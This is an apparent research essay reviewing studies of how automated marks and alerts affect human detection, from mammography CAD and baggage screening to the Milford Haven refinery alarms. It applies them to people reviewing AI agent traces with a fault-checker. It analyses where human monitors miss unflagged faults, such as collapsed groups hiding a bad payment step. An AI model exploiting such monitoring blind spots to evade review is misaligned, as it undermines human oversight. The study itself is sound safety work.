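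In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a Flinders University thesis, Nicoll (2024) also got mixed results. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Nicoll built a video game in which players watched a scene and clicked on any threats. Cues sometimes marked the common threats but never marked a rare kind. Nicoll tracked the players' eyes and measured how often they missed the rare threats.

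In the first experiment, each player did equal numbers of trials with and without cues, and the rare threat appeared repeatedly. Players did better on the common threats with cues. They tended to do worse on the rare threat with cues, but this difference was not reliable, even though cues clearly changed how much attention players gave to the cued characters.

In the second experiment, the rare threat appeared only once, which made it closer to a real surprise. Each player had just one kind of display, with informative cues, uninformative cues or no cues. Players with either kind of cue missed the rare threat more often than players without cues. When a third experiment repeated this in virtual reality, the results for informative cues were much the same, but players with uninformative cues did about as well as players with no cues.

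*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like clear evidence against tunneling. The researchers asked 140 people to click on every tank in grassland scenes that each contained up to eight. The marks were tank icons above the tanks, and they were 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% reliable.

The experiment defined reliability differently for its two groups. For the group whose system missed tanks, reliability was the share of tanks it marked, so at 25% icons appeared above 9 of 36 tanks. For the group whose system raised false alarms, reliability was the share of icons that were correct, so at 25% there were 9 icons above tanks and 27 above houses.

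People never missed more tanks overall when some were left unmarked than when none were marked. They spent longer on each scene when more icons were missing, which seems to have made up for the missing icons. But this result combines marked and unmarked tanks, so people might still have missed more of the unmarked ones than they would have with no marks. Suppose someone finds 90% of tanks unaided. At 85% reliability, with 30 tanks marked and six unmarked, that person could find all the marked tanks but only four of the unmarked ones. Overall detection would rise to 94%, even though detection of unmarked tanks had dropped from 90% to 67%.

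At 25% reliability, any hidden loss would have to be much smaller. To match the unaided total, the same person would have to find at least 87% of the 27 unmarked tanks, so the marks could have lowered that rate by only about three points. But people also had the least reason to trust the marks at this level. The experiment therefore provides the strongest evidence about tunneling at the reliability levels where Yeh and Wickens's results suggest it would be weakest.

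False alarms did much more harm. Even when only a small share of the icons were above houses, people missed more tanks than they did with no marks. Every tank in this group had an icon, so they missed targets that the system had marked correctly. As the number of false icons increased, they spent less time on each scene and clicked on more houses. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the participants were giving up. The falling number of tanks may also have contributed, because houses replaced tanks, and at 25% reliability only nine tanks remained across nine scenes.

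People trusted the two systems about equally, even though those using the false-alarm system were more than four times as likely to miss a target. Asking reviewers how much they trust a checker may therefore reveal little about how it affects their work. People missed more of the distant tanks, and false icons also had a stronger effect at that distance.

### Capture, surprise or clutter

These experiments suggest three possible reasons people miss an uncued target. The cue may hold their attention, they may not be expecting the target, or the symbols on the display may hide it or make it harder to pick out.

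Surprise clearly affects what people miss. In the 1998 experiment, people found nearly all of the soldiers, which were common and had no arrows, but missed more than a quarter of the nuclear devices near them. People in the grassland experiment had practiced with a system that was right only 25% of the time, so they knew that many tanks had no icon and compensated. In Nicoll's game, informative cues reliably increased misses when the rare threat appeared once, but not when it appeared repeatedly. However, the experiment with repeated threats also gave every player both kinds of trial, so repetition may not be the only reason the results differed.

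But surprise alone doesn't explain why people missed more devices near tanks than near soldiers, since the device was equally rare in both places. The arrow must have added to the misses, unless the tanks themselves did. Yeh and colleagues couldn't rule that out because they never showed tanks without arrows.

Warden and colleagues attribute the missed uncued targets in the Yeh experiments to clutter. They argue that images overlaid on the scene made small objects behind them harder to detect. The 2003 experiments partly support this explanation, because irrelevant information on the helmet-mounted display made targets harder to detect. In the 1998 experiment, people also found more nuclear devices when the display's symbols stayed aligned with the terrain as they moved their heads. This difference was reliable only for devices near soldiers, where there was no arrow, so the way a display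 presents its other symbols can affect detection even without a cue.

The difference between 100% and 75% reliable cues is harder to explain by clutter, because an arrow takes up the same amount of the view in both cases. People nevertheless found more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were less reliable. Nicoll's uninformative cues also test the clutter explanation, since they add symbols to the screen without guiding the player to a threat. They increased misses in the second experiment but made little difference in virtual reality, so clutter seems to be a real problem on some displays and a minor one on others.

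The remaining explanation is attention. The effect of reliability suggests that people partly choose how closely to follow a cue. If an arrow captured attention only because it was bright or sudden, it should do so just as strongly when it was often wrong. Nicoll's first experiment also shows that cues can shift attention without reliably increasing misses. Plausibly, people who trust a cue put less effort into looking elsewhere, and this leads to the most misses when they have no particular reason to expect anything there.

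In a trace, a warning icon usually sits beside a step and hides nothing, so clutter should matter less than on a helmet-mounted display. Reviewers should be most likely to miss an unmarked fault when they have learned to trust the marks and aren't looking for that kind of fault.

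## Radiologists reading scans with computer marks

Radiologists have worked with marks like these for decades. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas in a medical scan, usually with a box, circle or symbol, and leaves the decision about each area to a person. Most research on CAD concerns mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women without symptoms. A film reader, who may be a radiologist or another trained professional, looks at each woman's images and decides whether to recall her for more tests or wait until her next screening. If the reader doesn't recall a woman who has cancer, it may grow for years before anyone finds it.

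### Cancers without a mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) builds on a British trial of an early system, the R2 ImageChecker. Fifty readers had judged 180 cases both with and without its marks, and the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers or normal cases they recalled for further tests. But the software had failed on only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

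Alberdi and colleagues assembled a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had failed on 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial, 12 of them radiologists, read the set with the marks and recalled just 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers, six of them radiologists, judge the same cases without marks.

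| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Leaving them out raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% and 54%, which is still a large gap.

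The marks may not explain all of it. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with marks were less likely to recall every type of case, including correctly marked cancers and normal cases, although not all of these differences were statistically reliable. Perhaps they were just more reluctant to recall anyone. Still, the gap was 25 points for cancers with no marks and nine for correctly marked ones, so general reluctance is unlikely to be the whole story. (Correct marks should have helped the first group, so the underlying difference between the groups could be more than nine points.)

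The readers had good reason to feel reassured when a case had no marks. In each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, the software had left one or two cancers and between six and 11 normal cases unmarked, so between 8% and 25% of unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or a third. Nobody told the readers about the change, and many seem not to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five thought its marks were more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

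In an Italian experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), the same 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms twice, first without marks and then, one or two weeks later, with marks from a different CAD system. This avoided comparing different people. The local screening program had originally passed all 120 mammograms as negative, but in 31 cases the woman had developed cancer within two years.

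That system left 16 of the 31 cancers unmarked. When the radiologists read the scans without the computer's marks, they reported a suspicion in 77 of their 304 readings of these 16 cancers. When they read the scans with the marks, they did so in only 31. Nearly all of the 16 had only minimal signs, so many of the 77 suspicions were probably lucky guesses. But lucky guesses should have been about as common the second time, unless the lack of marks on these cancers discouraged the radiologists from guessing.

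This drop doesn't appear in the main result, which is that CAD raised detection from 32.2% to 42.1%. Ciatto and colleagues counted any cancer that a radiologist suspected without marks as detected with marks too, because they assumed that CAD should only add recalls, not make radiologists drop their own suspicions. If we count what the radiologists actually reported for the 16 unmarked cancers, 46 detections disappear, leaving at most 202 in 589 readings, or 34.3%. This reduces the gain from ten percentage points to at most about two. Most of the reported benefit therefore depended on radiologists keeping their suspicions about cancers the software hadn't marked, but in this experiment they often dropped them.

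### Effects on search and effects on judgment

These results don't show whether readers overlooked the unmarked cancers or saw them and dismissed them. Alberdi and colleagues think some readers may have searched less carefully when there were no marks, and others may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign it was harmless.

In *When and Why Might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used eye tracking to study how people search. The 47 participants, all novices, looked for a target letter among similar distractors in a noisy artificial image. For some participants, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, while the others saw no marks.

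The marks in the first experiment mainly helped people work out where the target might be. People with marks did better overall, but they looked at less of the image and missed more of the unmarked targets than people without marks did. In the second experiment, the marks mainly gave information about what an item was. People with marks again looked at less of the image, but they did no better overall and did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. Searching less of an image therefore doesn't always lead to more misses, presumably because people can skip parts where they were unlikely to miss anything.

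Marks can make people stop searching sooner. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), red circles marked the target most of the time in some searches and were often wrong in others. When a usually reliable circle was in the wrong place, people missed more targets than they did without circles, and they decided sooner that there was no target. Unreliable circles had neither effect. Yeh and Wickens similarly found that less reliable cues caused less tunneling when people searched for military targets.

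In *Low prevalence search for cancers in mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found evidence that computer marks affect judgment. They trained people to look for masses in mammogram images, using a single kind of cancer in some experiments and a range of cancerous and benign masses in others. Correct marks reduced misses, but wrong marks led people to miss more masses and raise more false alarms. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the marked area. Someone who wrongly calls a mass benign has already found it, so the mark must have affected more than their search.

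In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) also found in one experiment that people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when a box appeared elsewhere on the image. They report that this effect has appeared in some of their laboratory's experiments but not others, so it is less well established than the increase in misses.

The effect on judgment may matter more for experts than for novices. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of people searching chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. As in the chest X-ray study described earlier, readers had usually looked at the nodules they missed, and decision errors were the most common kind.

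### Why rare cancers make the problem worse

Half of the cases that Alberdi and colleagues used were cancers, compared with about 0.86% in British screening, according to Kunar and colleagues. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without marks. One explanation, according to Kunar and colleagues, is that people stop searching sooner because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they call something a target. Haste explains only part of the effect, because the effect persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering.

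The absence of a mark is also more reassuring when cancer is rarer. Suppose some CAD software leaves 10% of cancers and 27% of normal cases unmarked. Both figures are assumptions, though the software in the British trial also marked most normal cases. The table shows what a reader could then infer from the presence or absence of marks at two levels of prevalence.

| Share of cases that are cancers | Chance of cancer if there is a mark | Chance of cancer if there is no mark |
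|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 27% |
| 0.86% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

If half of all cases were cancers, a reader who cleared every unmarked case would miss a cancer in about one in four of them, and would soon find out if given feedback. In real screening, the same reader would miss a cancer in about one in 300 unmarked cases, and might not find out for years. A mark raises the chance of cancer only from 0.86% to 1.1%. Alberdi and colleagues point out that when software marks most normal cases, the absence of marks may be more informative than their presence.

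Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in Real Life*, used an artificial task modeled on mammography. Computer marks made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, especially when targets were rare. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments with a range of masses, however, people using computer-aided detection did not miss more masses when masses were rare. Both results can be true because software that marks most targets correctly can prevent enough misses to offset the usual increase when targets are rare, even while people miss more of the few targets it leaves unmarked.

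The effect of rarity on professionals is less certain. Kunar and colleagues describe a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancers into a screening service's normal work over six months. Readers missed more of these cancers than when cancers were common. But Kunar and colleagues also cite a 2003 study in which prevalence had little effect on how well readers detected a range of chest abnormalities, and Van De Luecht and Reed conclude that readers' expectations about prevalence don't directly affect how accurately they find lung nodules.

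An agent good enough for a company to trust with payments will rarely send money to a stranger. Its reviewers' situation is therefore closer to the second row of the table than to the first, at least for serious faults.

### Telling readers that the marks can be wrong

A warning is easy to give, so Kunar and Watson tested whether one would help. In each of three experiments, 40 people with no medical training looked for masses that the researchers had added to real mammograms. A red box correctly marked 60% of the masses, was in the wrong place for 20%, and was missing for the other 20%. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

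In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and half read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer. Which message they read made no difference to misses or false alarms.

Kunar and Watson made both messages much stronger in the second experiment. One group was told that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and to use them. The other group was told that the boxes were often incorrect, and to ignore them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a scan with no cancer. They did no worse than the other group when the box was right, so they evidently hadn't managed to ignore the boxes altogether.

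In both of these experiments, half of the images contained a target. The third experiment, which was the closest to real screening, repeated the strong messages but put targets in only 10% of the images. The warned group again raised fewer false alarms, but this time it did not miss fewer cancers.

Even the drop in misses in the second experiment has weak statistical support, which Kunar and Watson class as "anecdotal". The experiment also had no group without a message, so some of the difference could come from the comparison group following an instruction to use the boxes.

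The boxes were also much less trustworthy in the third experiment, because there were many more images without a cancer. In the second experiment, 57% of the images with a box had a cancer inside it, compared with only 20% in the third. People warned that boxes were often wrong could see this for themselves, which may be why the warning continued to reduce false alarms.

The warning did not reduce misses on images without a box in any of the three experiments. This isn't surprising, since it told people to distrust the boxes but gave them no reason to distrust an image without one. Similarly, a reviewer of the invented run who was told that warnings are often wrong might dismiss the three false alarms more quickly, but would have no new reason to open the fifth group. A message about misses, such as "this checker fails to mark three faults in ten", would be a better way to prompt that check,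 but Kunar and Watson did not test one.

Telling people how accurate a CAD system is can worsen their decisions, however. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (2024), people without medical training searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The study varied the system's accuracy and whether people were told it. Those who were told raised more false alarms and were worse at telling images with cancer from images without it, possibly because they took a high accuracy figure as a recommendation to follow the marks. With so few cancers, most marks could still be wrong even if the system's accuracy was high.

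### Marks after an unaided reading

Another remedy is to hide the marks until the reader has looked at the image without them. American regulators have required this order for some CAD systems. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) compared this order with showing the marks from the start in a laboratory task where cancers were rare. According to Kunar and Watson, people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared afterwards.

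A reader who knows that marks are coming may be less careful on the first look. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tracked the eye movements of non-experts searching artificial images for small clusters of specks. Before the marks appeared, people covered less of the image than they did in searches where no marks would follow, but in the end they found about as many of the unmarked targets.

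In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight experienced readers also noted any abnormalities in each mammogram before they looked at the marks. They had trained with the software for two months, on sets with fewer and fewer cancers, to get used to dismissing false alarms. They recalled 97 of the 119 cancers that had a correct mark (82%) and 29 of the 193 that did not (15%).

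This big difference is weak evidence about the effect of the marks, because people and software find many of the same cancers easy. The software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that the screening program had found at the time, but only 17% of those found later. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at all.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the 29 recalls show that missing marks didn't mislead the readers. The recalls do show that the readers sometimes acted on their own judgment. But we don't know how many of the 193 cancers the same readers would have recalled if they had never seen any marks, so we can't rule out that missing marks changed their minds in other cases.

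In their figures, 85 of the 193 cancers had marks only in the wrong place, and readers recalled 21 of these (25%). The other 108 had no marks, and readers recalled eight of them (7%). Readers in the Alberdi experiment showed the same pattern whether or not they saw the marks, so at least part of the difference must come from the images. Software may put marks on scans that look generally abnormal, and those scans would also worry a reader.

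Reading without marks first can protect a finding only if the reader still reports it after seeing the marks. Ciatto's radiologists also read without marks first, a week or two earlier, and they often failed to report the same suspicion when they read again with marks. A review tool could deal with this by saving the reviewer's own list of suspicious steps before it shows any warnings, and by asking for a reason before the reviewer removes a step from the list. This requires a complete unaided reading, which would take an hour for the 120-step run.

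### Marks on request

Some systems show nothing until the reader asks about a particular spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) tested one such system with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists, who read 120 cases with and without it. When a reader queried a location on a mammogram, the software displayed any finding there with a rating of how likely it was to be malignant. Forty of the cases contained a malignant mass that the original screening had missed. Kunar and Watson count the results among the favorable evidence for computer-aided detection.

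The experiments in *Worse in Real Life* also favor marks on request. Ordinary marks caused people to miss more unmarked targets, but the interactive system, which showed marks on request, did not, even when targets were rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection* points out that these experiments compared each system with having no marks, not with each other. Another experiment did compare the two directly, but its targets were common and readers saw some of the same mammograms more than once.

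Marks on request work well against errors of judgment, because the reader gets a second opinion on something they have already noticed. They can't draw attention to a spot the reader never looks at. That may be acceptable for a single X-ray, which a radiologist can take in at a glance. It would be a bigger drawback in a trace with 120 steps in collapsed groups, since the reviewer has to open the fifth group and suspect step 87 before asking about it. A reviewer may also drop a well-founded suspicion about the bank details after asking and learning that the checker found nothing.

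### Three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays

Marks don't always make radiologists search less. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes by hand to imitate software that is right on 80% of X-rays with nodules and 80% of those without. The radiologists knew these figures. They read all the X-rays with the boxes, then again without them at least two weeks later.

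When the box was correct, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer overall. Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly." AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that in a British eye-tracking study of colon scans, CAD similarly drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner but made them take longer to read each scan.

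A recent mammography study by Gommers and colleagues found the opposite effect on coverage. According to Matsumoto and colleagues' summary, readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. The order of the sessions may also partly explain the chest X-ray result. All three radiologists read with boxes first, so they may have been slower and more thorough in those sessions because the task was new.

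The eye-tracking analysis covers only X-rays with a correct box. But the paper's accuracy figures are enough to work out how each radiologist did on the 24 nodules without a correct box. Half of these X-rays had no box, and the other half had a box in the wrong place.

| Radiologist | Nodules found without a correct box, first session (boxes shown) | The same nodules, second session (no boxes) | Typical reading time with a correct box |
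|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 14.6 seconds |
| 2 | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 5.2 seconds |
| 3 | 13 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 13.2 seconds |

The second radiologist did far worse on these nodules when boxes appeared on other X-rays or elsewhere on the same X-ray, while two others did slightly better. The second radiologist's decisions agreed with the boxes on about 95% of the X-rays, which left very little independent judgment to catch the boxes' mistakes.

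Yet the second radiologist's overall results improved with the boxes. The share of nodules found rose from 79% to 81%, and the share of clear X-rays judged correctly rose from 63% to 82%. Both are close to the 80% built into the boxes. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the boxes had helped and miss that the radiologist had almost stopped finding nodules the boxes didn't mark. Three readers and 24 unmarked nodules are too few to show how common this is, but the finding is a good reason to report results separately for each reader and for unmarked cases.

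### The MASAI trial

Most of the studies above used old software, simulated marks or untrained participants. The strongest evidence in favor of AI in screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

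Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% with AI and 1.4% in the control group.

The number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, is a better test of whether readers missed important cancers than the number found at screening. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm. If marks or low scores had led radiologists to overlook many dangerous cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared in the AI group. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result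 met the trial's criterion for showing that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the interval, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%.

These results come from patients in a working screening program, so they are better evidence than any laboratory experiment about whether to use such a system. But they don't isolate the effect of the marks, because the AI group also differed from the control group in the risk scores and the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. A high score is a warning about the whole image, and it may have made radiologists look harder everywhere. Sorting also put a larger share of the cancers into one group, where radiologists would have had more reason to expect them. That alone could have reduced misses, since people miss more targets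 when targets are rare.

The results are also compatible with some harm from the marks. Radiologists in the AI group could have missed a few more unmarked cancers and still found more cancers overall, if the system helped them find enough others. To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would have to sort and score the mammograms the same way for both groups, use the same number of readers, and show the marks to only one group. It would also have to report separately on cancers the software left unmarked.

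## Warnings on whole groups: baggage X-rays and refinery alarms

A group badge means that something in the group may be wrong, but the reviewer has to find it. Airport security is a good place to study the difference this makes, because the software can put a frame around either the suspicious object or the X-ray image of the whole bag. Researchers call these direct and indirect cues, but "spot mark" and "whole-bag alert" are easier to tell apart.

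### A circle on the knife or a border around the bag

Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, compared a green circle around a potential target with a green border around any image the software flagged as containing one. Each aid came in a more reliable and a less reliable version. Participants screened luggage in two sessions, first with an aid and then without it, while a control group worked unaided in both.

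People made better use of the circle than of the border. A more reliable circle clearly improved their performance, but a more reliable border helped very little.

A spot mark on the wrong object, however, can do a lot of harm. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students looked for knives in grayscale images of bags. Spot marks helped the students, especially when the marks were highly reliable. But when the mark was on a harmless object and the knife was elsewhere in the bag, they missed most of the knives.

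In Goh's second session, people who had used an aid did better without it than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable circle had the largest advantage. They had also spent longer looking at the targets than people with the border had, which may have helped them recognize targets later. An accurate circle in effect trains people with labeled examples, but only of things the software can find.

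Later experiments also favor spot marks. In *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018), 140 people searched X-ray images for prohibited items. Twenty had no aid. The others had spot marks, whole-bag alerts, or a free choice of either aid or none, and the aids had either low or high reliability. Spot marks had a clear advantage in both detection and speed, and having a choice brought no benefit.

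Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, looked at why spot marks work better. Sixty participants saw each bag image for between a quarter of a second and three seconds, and decided whether to stop the bag for containing a knife. They did this unaided, with a mark on the suspected spot, and with "pass" or "stop" advice for the whole bag. Both aids helped when they were 90% reliable, the spot mark more so, but the benefit disappeared at 60% reliability.

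Liechty compared accuracy across the viewing times to estimate how fast people took in an image and how accurate they would become given enough time. The spot mark raised the accuracy they could eventually reach, perhaps because they could check a small area thoroughly, but it didn't make them faster. This suggests that looking at the whole bag for longer doesn't fully make up for not knowing where to look.

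"Stop" and "pass" helped less, which is odd because they were direct answers to the question the participants faced. Someone who always followed advice that was 90% reliable would be right about 90% of the time without looking at the bag. A plausible explanation is that people don't like to report a knife they can't find. A reviewer might likewise open a group with a badge, read 20 ordinary-looking steps and decide that the checker was wrong.

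### When the mark is wrong but the bag is right

Researchers call a mark on a harmless object a *miscue* when the real target is elsewhere in the same image. A miscue would be correct as an alert about the whole bag, so the same software is more accurate when it flags bags instead of individual objects.

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) used an aid that was 75% reliable. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife, and the aid raised an alarm on every such bag. Its only errors were false alarms and miscues, in which it marked something other than the weapon, and the two were equally common. If 75% is the share of bags it handled correctly, then of every 100 bags with a weapon it marked the weapon in 75 and something else in 25, and it raised a false alarm on 25 of every 100 harmless bags. Of those 125 alarms,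 75 (60%) were right as spot marks and 100 (80%) were right as whole-bag alerts.

The participants were 30 certified screeners and 31 students. Half of each group had the aid and could switch between no cue, a frame around the bag and a frame around the object. Students with the aid did better than students without it, but screeners with the aid did no better than screeners without it. The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, both when it raised an alarm and when it reported no target. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while novices used it as a guide.

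Screeners may instead have agreed with the aid more often simply because they were right more often. The experiment measured compliance as the share of alarms after which the person rejected the bag, and reliance as the share of "no target" messages after which the person passed it. A perfect screener who ignored the aid would score 80% for compliance, because 80% of the alarms were on bags with weapons, and 100% for reliance. The same problem would affect any study of trace review that measured trust by how often reviewers agreed with a checker.

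Chavaillaz and colleagues also argue that a frame around one object could make people miss other, unmarked threats, and that a frame around the whole bag might reduce this risk. They didn't test this, but Huegli and colleagues later tested a similar risk with professionals.

The experiment simulated software that looks only for explosives, while screeners must also find guns and knives. After exclusions, it had 99 working airport screeners. They judged 534 realistic color images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, and had 15 seconds for each image. In every group, the software correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs and put 32 marks in wrong places. For one group, all 32 wrong marks were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or a knife, but not on the weapon. For a third, 16 were on harmless bags and 16 were on bags with a gun or a knife.

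Screeners missed more knives when the software produced miscues, even though they were trained professionals, had practiced on 66 images with feedback, and knew that an alarm might mean a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues had chosen knives because they are harder to see than guns, and had expected miscues to reduce detection of knives more.

When a bag contained a knife, a mark in the wrong part of the bag was worse than no mark. This result and the missed nuclear devices in the 1998 experiment suggest that a mistaken warning on step 85 might lead a reviewer to open the fifth group but then look at the wrong line.

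Huegli and colleagues recommend either giving screeners clear instructions or sending every marked bag straight to a second inspection, which may include opening it by hand. The second option turns a mark on one spot into an alert about the whole bag. In the group with only miscues, all 80 alarms were on bags that contained something prohibited, so a second inspection would have been justified. In the group with only false alarms, it would have been unnecessary for 32 of the 80 bags.

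A review tool could similarly require the reviewer to read a whole group whenever it contains a warning. For the invented run, that means reading 60 steps, which would take about half an hour. The rule would protect against a warning on the wrong step, but it would not lead the reviewer to step 87, whose group has no warnings. It would also take a lot of time if the checker raised many false alarms.

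### The explosion at Milford Haven

In all of these experiments, people could see the whole bag as soon as it appeared. Oil refinery operators can't see the whole plant and instead follow thousands of valves, levels and flows on a set of computer displays, each covering one part.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of its units. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe elsewhere in the refinery and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

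The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and found that liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was closed. Once the vessel was full, the liquid spilled into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and couldn't handle that much liquid. HSE's short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, notes that the control system showed the valve as open. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose possible consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

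According to HSE's full report of 1997, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system had 2,040 alarms, and 87% of them were high priority.

With so many alarms at the top level, operators could learn almost nothing from an alarm's priority. If the 275 alarms had the same mix as the whole system, about 239 were high priority. Operators who ignored all the others would still have had a new high-priority alarm every 2.8 seconds. Later guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, suggests giving high priority to about 5% of alarms. On the same assumption, there would have been about 14 high-priority alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 47 seconds. Two people could have read those, but whether the most important alarms were among them would depend on who assigned the priorities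 and how well.

The operators never found the closed valve. Its indicator read "open", which was worse than a missing warning because it would have given an operator looking for the fault a reason to move on from the valve. The equivalent in an agent trace is a check mark on a faulty step.

Comparing the total liquid entering the vessel with the total leaving it would have exposed the problem, whatever the valve's indicator showed. But HSE found that the control panel graphics didn't give operators the process overviews they needed. It recommended overview displays that include such totals where appropriate. It also recommended that operators be able to tell alarms for safety-critical equipment, including the flare system, from other alarms.

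HSE established that there were too many alarms, that the overviews were inadequate and that the valve's indicator was wrong, but these findings don't show attentional tunneling, in which the operators' attention would have stayed on one thing for too long. A new alarm every 2.4 seconds could just as easily have made them switch from one problem to the next before they understood any of them. The best evidence for tunneling is the effort to keep the unit running, since Wickens's definition includes holding on to one goal for longer than is optimal. But that effort could also have come from poor emergency procedures, or from operators reasonably believing what the displays showed. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which displays the operators opened, in what order and for how long.

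### Looking through a keyhole

David Woods, an American researcher who studies how people handle complex systems, compares a computer screen to a keyhole. The system behind it may have hundreds of displays, but the screen shows only a few at a time. In *How Not to Have to Navigate Through Too Many Displays*, Woods and Watts (1997) describe how people have to decide where to look next without seeing what is there, and how moving between displays competes with the work the displays are meant to support.

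Older control rooms had a wall of instruments and alarm lights, each in a fixed place. Operators could notice an odd pattern across the room while doing something else. When the same readings move to separate computer displays, an operator has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

People under pressure may avoid looking at all. In the 1990s, Cook and Woods studied doctors who were starting to use a new computerized monitor during heart operations. The monitor could show many displays, but the doctors tended to set up one arrangement in advance and leave it alone when they were busy.

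Collapsed groups turn a trace into this kind of system. A simple calculation shows how much a reviewer might lose. Let r be the chance that the reviewer reads the part of the run with the fault, q the chance of recognizing the fault after reading it, and s the chance of noticing it while only scrolling past. Then

chance of catching the fault in a flat list = rq + (1 − r)s

chance of catching it in a closed group = rq

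The difference is (1 − r)s, the value of a chance glance. It grows as r falls, and badges on other groups will tend to lower r.

Suppose a reviewer reads the fifth group in 20% of cases and recognizes the fault in 60% of those, so that r is 0.2 and q is 0.6. Step 87 looks like forty other steps, so s might be only 0.05. Over 100 such runs, the reviewer would catch the fault 16 times with a flat list and 12 times with closed groups. For a more conspicuous fault, such as a page of error messages, s might be 0.3, and the reviewer would catch it 36 times with a flat list and 12 times with closed groups. These numbers are invented, but they show that hiding steps does the most harm when the fault is easy to see. An automatic checker will probably mark many of those faults anyway, so the main danger is a fault that would be obvious to a person but that the checker isn't built to detect.

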